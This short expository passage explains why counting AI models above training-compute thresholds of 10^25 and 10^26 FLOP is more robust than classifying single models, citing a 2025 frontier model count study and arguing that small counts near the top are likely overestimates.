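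Counting how many models exceed a threshold is easier than classifying a particular one, because some errors cancel. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites estimates that about 30 public models had exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP by April 2025 and two had exceeded 10²⁶. Its analysis of how developers divide compute among models implies that each tenfold range of compute, up to the largest models, should contain roughly the same number of models. Errors therefore move about as many models above 10²⁵ as below it. Near the largest training runs, more models fall just under a threshold than over it, so random errors tend to inflate the count. A small count above 10²⁶ is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.
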